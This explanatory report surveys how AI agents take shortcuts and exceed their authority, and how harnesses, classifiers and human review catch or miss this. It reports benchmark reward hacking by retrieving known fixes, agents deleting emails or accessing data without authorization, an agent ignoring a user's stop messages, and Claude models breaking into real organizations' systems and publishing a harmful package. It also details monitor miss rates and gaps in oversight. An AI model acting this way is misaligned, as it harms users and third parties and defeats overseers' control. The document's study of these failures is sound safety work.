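Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, searched for a narrower kind of shortcut, in which an agent finds an existing fix instead of working one out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's audit of SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to fix bugs that developers of public software have already fixed. An auditing agent read the task and transcript for each of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed, and judged whether Claude had taken this shortcut.

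According to this audit, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all the runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark had left in the agent's folder. These percentages depend on the judgment of the auditor model, and Jain gives no figures for its accuracy.

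The set-up could also prompt an agent to look for an existing solution. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a fault with the copy of the program installed on its machine. That copy already included the fix, so the fault did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Whether looking up an existing fix counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A developer with a real fault would usually be glad if the agent found one. In its background material on cheating in evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that the solution was unwelcome. By that standard, a looked-up fix is a shortcut on a benchmark meant to measure the ability to repair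 code, because the score no longer measures that ability.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness, which removed the version history and blocked all network access except software package downloads. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. NIST cites a similar result from Scale AI, which also evaluates models. When Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

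Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 percentage points in the stricter harness, much less than the audit might suggest. If 63% of its successes relied on a retrieved fix, those runs contributed about 55 of its original 87 points. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The true share may be higher, because the stricter harness also blocked access to documentation and other legitimate help.

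## Experiments with explicit limits: catching actions the user did not authorize

An agent can produce exactly what a user wanted and still exceed its authority. Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already deleted several of the emails, all of them old promotions. Neither a check of the list nor a check for the loss of important emails would find a problem, even though the user had asked only for suggestions and had not authorized any deletions.

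In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether agents stay within their authorization, separately from whether they complete the task or cause harm. For each task, they write a contract that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there in the user's name. One agent posted sensitive code in a reply and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

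### Ordinary pressure and malicious instructions

The resulting benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases, in areas such as office work, travel and healthcare. Every task can be completed using only permitted actions. The sandbox leaves the forbidden actions possible, because blocking them would hide what the agent would have done. A simulated user answers the agent's questions. The researchers ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs.

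Agents acted out of scope in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM-5.3 in another. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so success did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its limits. Extra reasoning made no overall difference. The rate was 19.8% on tasks where the forbidden action caused no direct harm. These tasks accounted for 37% of all runs with out-of-scope actions, which a benchmark that checked only for harm would have missed.

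The researchers compared sources of pressure using 87 pairs of tasks. One version of each pair contained a malicious instruction or a forged document, such as a fake approval. The other contained only ordinary pressure, such as a permitted route that took more steps or an urgent item next to the one the user had asked about. Agents acted out of scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious instructions, and all four models did so more often under ordinary pressure. This may be because developers train models to resist planted instructions, while a tempting shortcut doesn't look like an attack, but the study didn't test this explanation. A filter that removes planted instructions would do nothing about ordinary pressure.

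Zhang, Li and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go out of scope is therefore too strong, and everyday requests may cause far fewer problems. However, the runs lasted only about five minutes, and longer work gives an agent more opportunities to go out of scope.

Agents acted out of scope in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may not be the reason for the difference, since a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. In 68% of the 313 out-of-scope runs in which the agent contacted the user, it asked nothing until after its first forbidden action.

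### A permitted route beside an easier forbidden one

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents choose between a permitted route that takes some effort and a forbidden one that looks more useful. In one example, the user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. Those details are enough to write the email, but an agent might also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

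Their Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 such tasks. The researchers describe the agent's limits as

B = (D, T, S, H),

where D is the data it may use, T the tools, S the extent of the task and H how long it may continue. The temptation comes from the results of permitted steps. A record might include a remark that makes another file seem relevant, without telling the agent to open it. Fixed rules then compare each tool call with a list of forbidden calls, matching the tool's name and the relevant arguments.

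The main experiment covered 13 models. The table shows five of them, with the share of runs in each category.

| Model | Completed the task | Acted out of scope | Completed it within scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

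The models that completed the most tasks also went out of scope most often. Llama-4-Maverick rarely finished its work even when it stayed within its limits, so its low violation rate is not evidence of restraint. Ministral-3-14B completed fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but completed many more without a violation. Ranking models by completion alone would therefore place Claude Sonnet 4.6 above Ministral-3-14B, which is the wrong order for a user who cares about permission.

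Out-of-scope actions were usually avoidable. In 86% of the tasks analyzed, some model finished within scope at least once. However, a person who audited 20 of the tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70% of them, so some violations may reflect faulty tasks.

Task selection also raised the rates, because the researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a forbidden step. Half of the trial runs came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which later had the highest out-of-scope rate in the main experiment. Cao and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a stress test rather than an estimate of ordinary behavior.

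Unnecessary access to data was the most common violation, usually early or midway through a run. In the second half of a run, agents tended to extend the task or keep working after finishing it. Limits on data access therefore matter most while an agent is gathering information, and a check on whether the task is already complete matters more later.

### Security tests with and without a limit

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, each a simulated security test of a website in which the agent has to retrieve a secret code. Eight models attempted each task without any limit, to show whether they could find the code. They also attempted it with a stated limit that left no permitted way to get the code, so the right response was to stop.

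In one task, the agent logs in to a helpdesk as an ordinary employee and checks whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The instructions forbid changing a ticket's owner. The agent cannot open the ticket directly, but it can use an internal function to assign the ticket to itself and then read the code inside.

A script checks whether the agent submitted the right code. In runs with a limit, the agent could have obtained that code only through a forbidden action, so submitting it proves a violation. The script found 227 violations in 1,440 such runs. It can miss violations, because an agent that didn't submit the code may have stopped at the limit, crossed it without finding the code, or found the code and decided not to submit it.

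The researchers therefore had a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, search the full record of every run the script had not caught. To report a violation, the judge had to cite the call that crossed the limit. It flagged 331 more runs. In 46 of them, the code appeared in a tool's output but not in the submission, and a simple text search would have found these. The other 285 contained no code to search for, so catching them with fixed rules would have required a list of every forbidden address, identity and operation for each task.

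An expert checked the judge on 100 runs without a submitted code, half of which the judge had flagged. Of the 50 flags, 36 (72%) were correct. If the same share of all 331 flags were correct, the estimated violation rate across the runs with a limit would fall from 39% to 32%. The expert found no violations in the 50 unflagged runs, but at 95% confidence, the judge could still have missed violations in almost 6% of all unflagged runs, or about 50.

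The full record also shows violations that the success rates miss. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the code in 81% of runs without a limit and submitted it in only 9% of runs with one, but the two checks together found violations in 30% of its limited runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less capable, retrieving the code in 71% of runs without a limit, but it crossed the limit in 66% of runs with one.

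These figures probably overstate what would happen in work that an agent can finish legitimately. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks with and without an explicit statement of what they were allowed to do. In Claude Code, the rate of out-of-scope actions was 0% with the statement and 17.1% without it. Explicit limits may work much better when the agent can finish the task within them, though the two studies also differ in other ways. In *ScopeBench*, stating the limits in a casual sentence or in a formal set of rules led to almost the same overall rate of violations.

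### Detecting a violation after the run or before the action

The rates above measure how often agents act out of scope. They are much weaker evidence of whether an ordinary harness would detect those actions, because the researchers knew in advance what to look for.

The rules in the Authorization Drift Benchmark give the same verdict every time, but they miss any violation they don't list. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the AuthorizationBench runs using the complete record and the final state of the files. It agreed with a person on 97 of 100 runs, but both were checking against a list of forbidden actions written for the task. In one disagreement, the user had asked the AI agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket types. The person thought this went beyond what the user had authorized, while the judge considered it useful context.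 The ScopeBench judge also had a description of the forbidden actions that the agent could not see.

A harness that checks actions before they run has less information. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that judges given only a fixed policy, without the user's request, missed nearly all violations. The best judge with more context reached an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for agreement among experts.

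### Turning an instruction into an enforced limit

A harness can avoid some of this judgment by making the forbidden action impossible. A user might write, "suggest which emails to delete, but do not delete any". In the model's context, this instruction guides the agent but does not prevent it from deleting emails, and the instruction can be lost. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent's memory system dropped a very similar instruction.

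The harness can instead give the agent tools for searching and reading emails but none for changing them. The model may still request a deletion, but the harness has no operation to carry it out. If the agent can also run shell commands, it might write a script that contacts the mail service directly. The harness then needs a credential, such as an access key, that the mail service accepts only for reading. If the agent has no other way into the account, read-only access enforces the ban completely. The agent can still do its job, because suggestions require only text. But read-only access doesn't control which private emails the agent reads.

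Many tasks require the agent to change things, so the harness has to select tools and restrict how the agent uses them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a way to build an allow-list, which names the permitted tools and blocks all others. Before the run, a model reads the request and the full catalog of tools, and lists those the task needs. It can also limit a tool's arguments to values the request determines, and require one call to come before another. The model receives no data from the run, so text in an email the agent opens later cannot expand the list.

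For the request "delete everything in the folder Old Offers", the list could permit the delete tool only when its folder argument is "Old Offers". Someone must also decide whether the harness allows or blocks a call when the rule cannot be evaluated, for example because the call leaves out the folder. Allowing such calls keeps the agent working, but a faulty rule then offers no protection.

The harness can run these rules as small programs before each action. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, built such a harness for agents that write mathematical proofs about software. Before each edit, one program compares the new text with the old and denies the edit if it adds a command for leaving a proof unfinished. Another blocks shell commands that delete files. Checks that need the finished work, such as whether the proof is valid, run at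 the end of the agent's turn.

No rule of this kind can fully enforce "only delete unimportant emails". The harness could limit deletion to mailing-list messages more than a year old. But that rule would allow the agent to delete the only copy of a receipt if it came from a mailing-list address, and would stop it from deleting a worthless message from a colleague. A stricter rule would protect more of the important emails but also keep more of the unimportant ones. Which emails are unimportant depends on the user, so a model or the user has to judge individual messages.

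Fixed rules can still limit the damage from a wrong judgment. The delete tool could move messages to a trash folder for 30 days instead of erasing them, and the harness could pause after 20 deletions until the user has checked the results.

### Safeguards tested in experiments

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) directly tests a rule that runs before each action. The agent had to complete a verification step before changing any records. Without enforcement, 4.3% of changes were made before verification. When the harness checked the condition at every tool that could change a record, none of 467 changes were. A working check should produce zero by design, so the more useful result is that it did not reduce the agent's success rate, which was 49% with the check and 46% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

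The results depended heavily on where the harness applied the condition. Another version, which divided the work into phases and restricted what the agent could do in each, left the rate of early changes at 4.4% and cut task success to 20%. Both tests used one model, and neither showed whether the user wanted the changes made after verification.

More planning does not reliably keep agents within their limits. Cao and colleagues tested four models in a harness that plans the whole task before carrying it out. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the out-of-scope rate fell from 61% to 8%, largely because the agent accomplished less. Even among the runs that stayed within scope, the success rate fell from 94% to 23%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the out-of-scope rate rose.

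In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce unnecessary access to private data. When a user asks a banking agent to "check my balance", one tool is enough, but the agent may also retrieve the transaction history and card details. Across the seven models tested, agents called an average of about 1.7 times as many tools as the request required.

Listing exactly the necessary tools in the prompt lowered this ratio to 0.96, and agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. The researchers took the list from the benchmark's answer key, which a real harness would not have. When they added unnecessary tools to the list, agents used them roughly in proportion to the number added. An overly broad allow-list therefore offers limited protection, even if the harness enforces it perfectly.

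To explain this behavior, Zhang, Wan and colleagues compare two costs. If c⁻ is the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and c⁺ the cost of calling an unnecessary one, the cheapest policy on average is to call a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it exceeds

c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻).

An agent that treats omitting a necessary call as four times as bad as making an unnecessary one would call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being necessary. The researchers present this as an interpretation and do not claim that models do this calculation. It fits their finding that excess calls were rare for precise requests and common for vague ones, which make more tools seem relevant.

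They also tested a method that needs no answer key. Before running any tool calls, the agent planned them, justified each one from the user's words, and removed those it could not justify. On less precise requests, this reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%, while the share of necessary tools called fell from 94% to 89%. Most of the effect came from the removal step. When agents wrote justifications but removed nothing, unnecessary access rose by 9%.

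Some of the removed calls might have been helpful. People who reviewed a sample of the excess calls judged 71% unwanted, 12% wanted and the rest neutral. The benchmark is based on a very literal reading of requests, and some users would be happy for an agent to anticipate their next question.

### When every step is permitted

Even exact rules for individual actions can allow a result that the user never authorized. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox without deleting anything. The harness blocks the delete tool but lets the agent move messages and change folder settings. The agent moves 400 old emails to a new folder and sets that folder to delete its contents after 30 days. The harness permits each call, even though together they cause the emails to be deleted.

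Huang argues that this gap exists because people authorize tasks, while harnesses usually control single operations. In Huang's example, a record could show 47 approved steps without showing their overall result. Asking the user to approve every step might not help, because the user might see nothing wrong with moving emails or changing a folder setting.

The harness could take earlier actions into account, for example by forbidding automatic deletion in any folder that contains messages the agent has moved. But somebody would have to foresee this combination, just as they would have to foresee a dangerous single command. A judge that reads the whole run could detect a combination nobody foresaw, but only after the agent had carried it out.

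Another approach is to define the result before the agent starts. Huang points to programming tools that ask users to approve a desired end state before the agent writes any code. For the inbox, the approved end state might be that every message stays available indefinitely. The harness could then compare the messages and the deletion settings before and after the run. Counting the messages would not be enough, because all 400 would still be there when the agent finished.

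Huang's essay does not test this approach experimentally, and the approach works only when someone can state the desired result precisely. A user who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" may not know the right result until they see it.

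## Human approval and review: user studies and usage records

People often recognize a wrong result that they would not have thought to rule out beforehand. They also know things that no test or instruction file contains, such as which emails matter to them or which delivery charges the shop has dropped. A harness can draw on this knowledge by requesting approval for each action or for a plan before work starts, letting the person interrupt a run, or presenting the finished work for review.

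### What a person could notice at each point

In the shipping project, where the developer asked the agent to "get rid of the failing tests", each design would give the developer a different view of the three possible shortcuts.

| Design | Reward hacking: hard-coded charges | Literal compliance: deleted tests | Out-of-scope action: a change to the live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Visible in the edit, if the developer reads the code | Visible as a request to delete three files | Visible if the request shows the database command, but not if a script contains it |
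| Approving a plan | Visible only if the plan goes into that much detail | Visible if the plan proposes deletion | Visible only if the agent already intends it |
| Interrupting a run | Visible to a developer who follows the edits | Visible, perhaps after the deletion | Visible, perhaps after the change |
| Reviewing finished work | Visible in the changed code | Visible in the list of changed files | Usually invisible, because the database is not among the project's files |

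Plan approval works best against literal compliance. A plan is short and shows how the agent interprets the request, so the developer can correct a misreading before the agent acts on it. But an agent that finds a database password halfway through the work may use it even though the plan never mentioned a database. A developer who approves each action can catch that later step, but sees only one request at a time. A developer who reviews the finished work can see all the file changes together, but only after the agent has acted.

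### What approval rates show

Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them closely.

The rate alone can't establish that. Suppose a share b of requests deserves refusal, and a user refuses a share d of those and a share f of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

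A = 1 − bd − (1 − b)f.

If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a user who judges every request correctly and a user who refuses 3% at random both approve 97%, but the second lets through almost all of the bad ones. If only one request in a thousand deserves refusal, users who approve 97% refuse at least 29 harmless requests per thousand. Most requests probably deserve approval, because agents ask permission for many routine commands.

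Users' settings are better evidence of how little people review, because they show how many users have turned off requests in which they could have noticed a shortcut. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. For most of them, the rule was broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

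Users treat plans quite differently and reject 39% of them, which suggests that people exercise judgment when the question is worth their attention. The rejections don't show that users catch shortcuts, because a user may reject a sound plan only because they prefer another approach.

### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether a command may run, so the user no longer has to approve each one. The engineering post describes a version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It did not receive the agent's explanations, which might have persuaded it to approve a command, or the output of tools, which might have contained malicious instructions.

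The classifier has a fast first stage that leans toward blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about only the calls the first one flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Both stages together wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the overeager actions.

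If one call in a thousand were overeager, only about 17% of the blocks would be correct. False alarms do little harm, though, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. It is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The examples also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out anything that nobody noticed.

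In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite a project's shared history. The user could answer that question immediately, but the classifier has to infer the answer from what the user wrote.

Auto mode also covers only some kinds of shortcut. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because the user can review those edits later. In the shipping project, the agent could hard-code the charges or empty the test files without triggering a check. Anthropic designed the classifier to stop dangerous actions, and a hard-coded charge is not dangerous in that sense, so someone still has to review the code.

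### An experiment with planted commands

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

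The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the classifier missed tended to be harder for people to catch too.

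Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of drop, which is far better evidence of fatigue than the overall acceptance rate is. Some of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest.

The experiment doesn't measure how well a careful developer protects a valuable project. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, even though a reviewer could have caught every planted command by refusing everything. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. Because the planted commands were openly dangerous,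 the result doesn't show how often people would notice hard-coded answers or a deleted test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions rather than all use of either mode.

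Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already reads every request carefully. The testers' average is weak evidence about how such a person would perform.

### Watching a run and interrupting it

As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750. It also reports how often users interrupted a turn, meaning the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.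 Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

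According to a classification by Claude, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These categories can't be used to count the shortcuts people caught, because a developer who stopped an agent from deleting tests could fall into either one.

People also supervise agents less as tasks grow more complex. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Few people will watch an agent closely through its longest turns. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between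 October 2025 and January 2026.

A person who notices a problem also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home, to archive old email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway.

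Yue saw this from her phone and told the agent to stop. PC Gamer describes screenshots in which she first wrote "do not do that" and then tried other wordings. None of them stopped the agent. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She ran to the Mac mini and, as Tom's Hardware reports, shut down the agent's processes there.

Yue said the method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the agent's context, which removed the instruction to wait. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. The news reports rely on her posts and screenshots and don't establish how much email she lost. PC Gamer raises the possibility that the incident wasn't real, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cautiously describes it as an attempt to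 delete emails.

By Yue's account, she knew what she had authorized and detected the violation as it happened, but her messages did not stop the agent. Another user on X replied that sending the word "stop" would have ended the run. If so, the harness had a stop command, but Yue needed to know its exact wording while her email was being deleted. A button that halts the agent's processes directly would not depend on the wording of a message or how the model interprets it. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions.

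### More code than people can review

When developers let agents work unattended, they rely more on reviewing the finished code. In many companies, a developer submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI.

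The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median size of a pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company kept up with the growing volume of pull requests mainly by automating review. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these changes cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

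The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback, which the company could not increase by sending more work. The records don't prove that reviewers became careless, since a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

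He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly level or fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are poorly suited to detecting shortcuts. Hard-coded shipping charges, for example, would lead to a correction only after someone noticed that customers were paying the wrong amount. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss many defects and incidents. Nobody planted known faults, so the study can't show what share of such faults the human or automated reviewers would have found.

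Human reviewers still engaged with AI-written code. After the company set its target, pull requests that it labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval or closure. The company did not apply the label at random, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work developers gave to AI.

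The case comes from one company that had embraced AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so output may not grow as fast elsewhere. Where it does, requiring a person to approve every change guarantees very little unless the company also provides enough reviewer time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

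### Expertise and intent

Reviewers also need to know the field. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). Its six runs started from a record-holding program that people had already optimized heavily and that took about 86 seconds. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result can appear to make progress without really improving the program. When METR timed the final programs again, all the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

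GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5% respectively. Repeated timing could show that their programs were faster, but not whether the changes belonged in the project, so METR relied on the contest's maintainer to judge that. The maintainer considered only about 70% of the best models' contributions suitable for inclusion. According to The Decoder, the maintainer found many of the ideas unoriginal but praised one clever low-level optimization by GPT-5.5. The rejected contributions weren't necessarily shortcuts. A reviewer without the maintainer's experience could have confirmed the faster times and accepted every contribution.

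The best argument for involving people is that they can say what the work is for, which a test captures only in part. A test can check the charge for one order, but it can't show whether the shop has stopped delivering to a region or whether a customer would consider the charge fair. When instructions conflict, the person who wrote them can decide which matters more. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, one sentence stating the priority ended the cheating.

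The amount of detail a person provides also affects how difficult an agent's benchmark tasks are. Li and colleagues, whose HackBench was discussed earlier, also asked an agent to create benchmarks of difficult research tasks. In one, the solver had to decide whether authors' replies resolved peer reviewers' criticisms. When a person gave the agent only a one-sentence aim, the tasks were fairly easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100. When a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, the score fell to 65.9. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it fell from 90.7 to 84.4.

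An agent could make a benchmark harder without making it better, by making its tasks impossible, so Li and colleagues used AI judges to check the tasks for correctness, feasibility and usefulness. The detailed instructions came with selected sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a clearer purpose from the effect of better sources. It still suggests that a person who only states a goal and approves the result leaves many important decisions to the agent.

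People can't specify everything in advance, so agents also need to ask questions. In Anthropic's usage records, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping on its own was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question lets the user supply a missing intention without watching the whole run, but only if the agent asks early enough, and in the AuthorizationBench runs that went out of scope, it often asked too late.

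## Company monitoring and incident reports

AI developers run very large numbers of their own agents to train and test them, usually with no user present to answer questions or notice mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of what their monitoring of these runs had caught, missed or found late. Unlike the experiments described so far, some of these incidents affected outsiders. The accounts include only incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of incidents the companies detect.

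### A search that another company's incident prompted

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this news led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents, although none of its monitors had raised an alarm.

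The search covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked a fictional company to retrieve a hidden code. It began on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company knew.

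The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, although finding them took only a day once somebody looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for events this rare. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500, so a random 10% sample would probably have missed at least five. But if a judge had read every transcript and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of clean runs, it would have raised about 141 false alarms.

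The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had also failed to detect the intrusions. The fastest response came from PyPI, the public repository for Python software, where Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful package. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

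A live monitor would have had far more time to act than PyPI did, because Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but published the package only after about 1,400. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began. It then built a classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic also paused some training to give itself time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

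### The transcripts the search missed

To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts in the July search, and the agent missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate independently. In a September assessment, Anthropic reported that the batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

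That incident went unnoticed for about seven months because the search had never selected its transcript for a judge to review. Preparing for an outside investigation exposed the gap before the investigators began, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see the records.

The fourth incident also shows how a fault in the harness can push an agent toward a shortcut. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task with the command provided, but another misconfiguration stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving agents a way to abandon the task sharply reduced cheating by some models.

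Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

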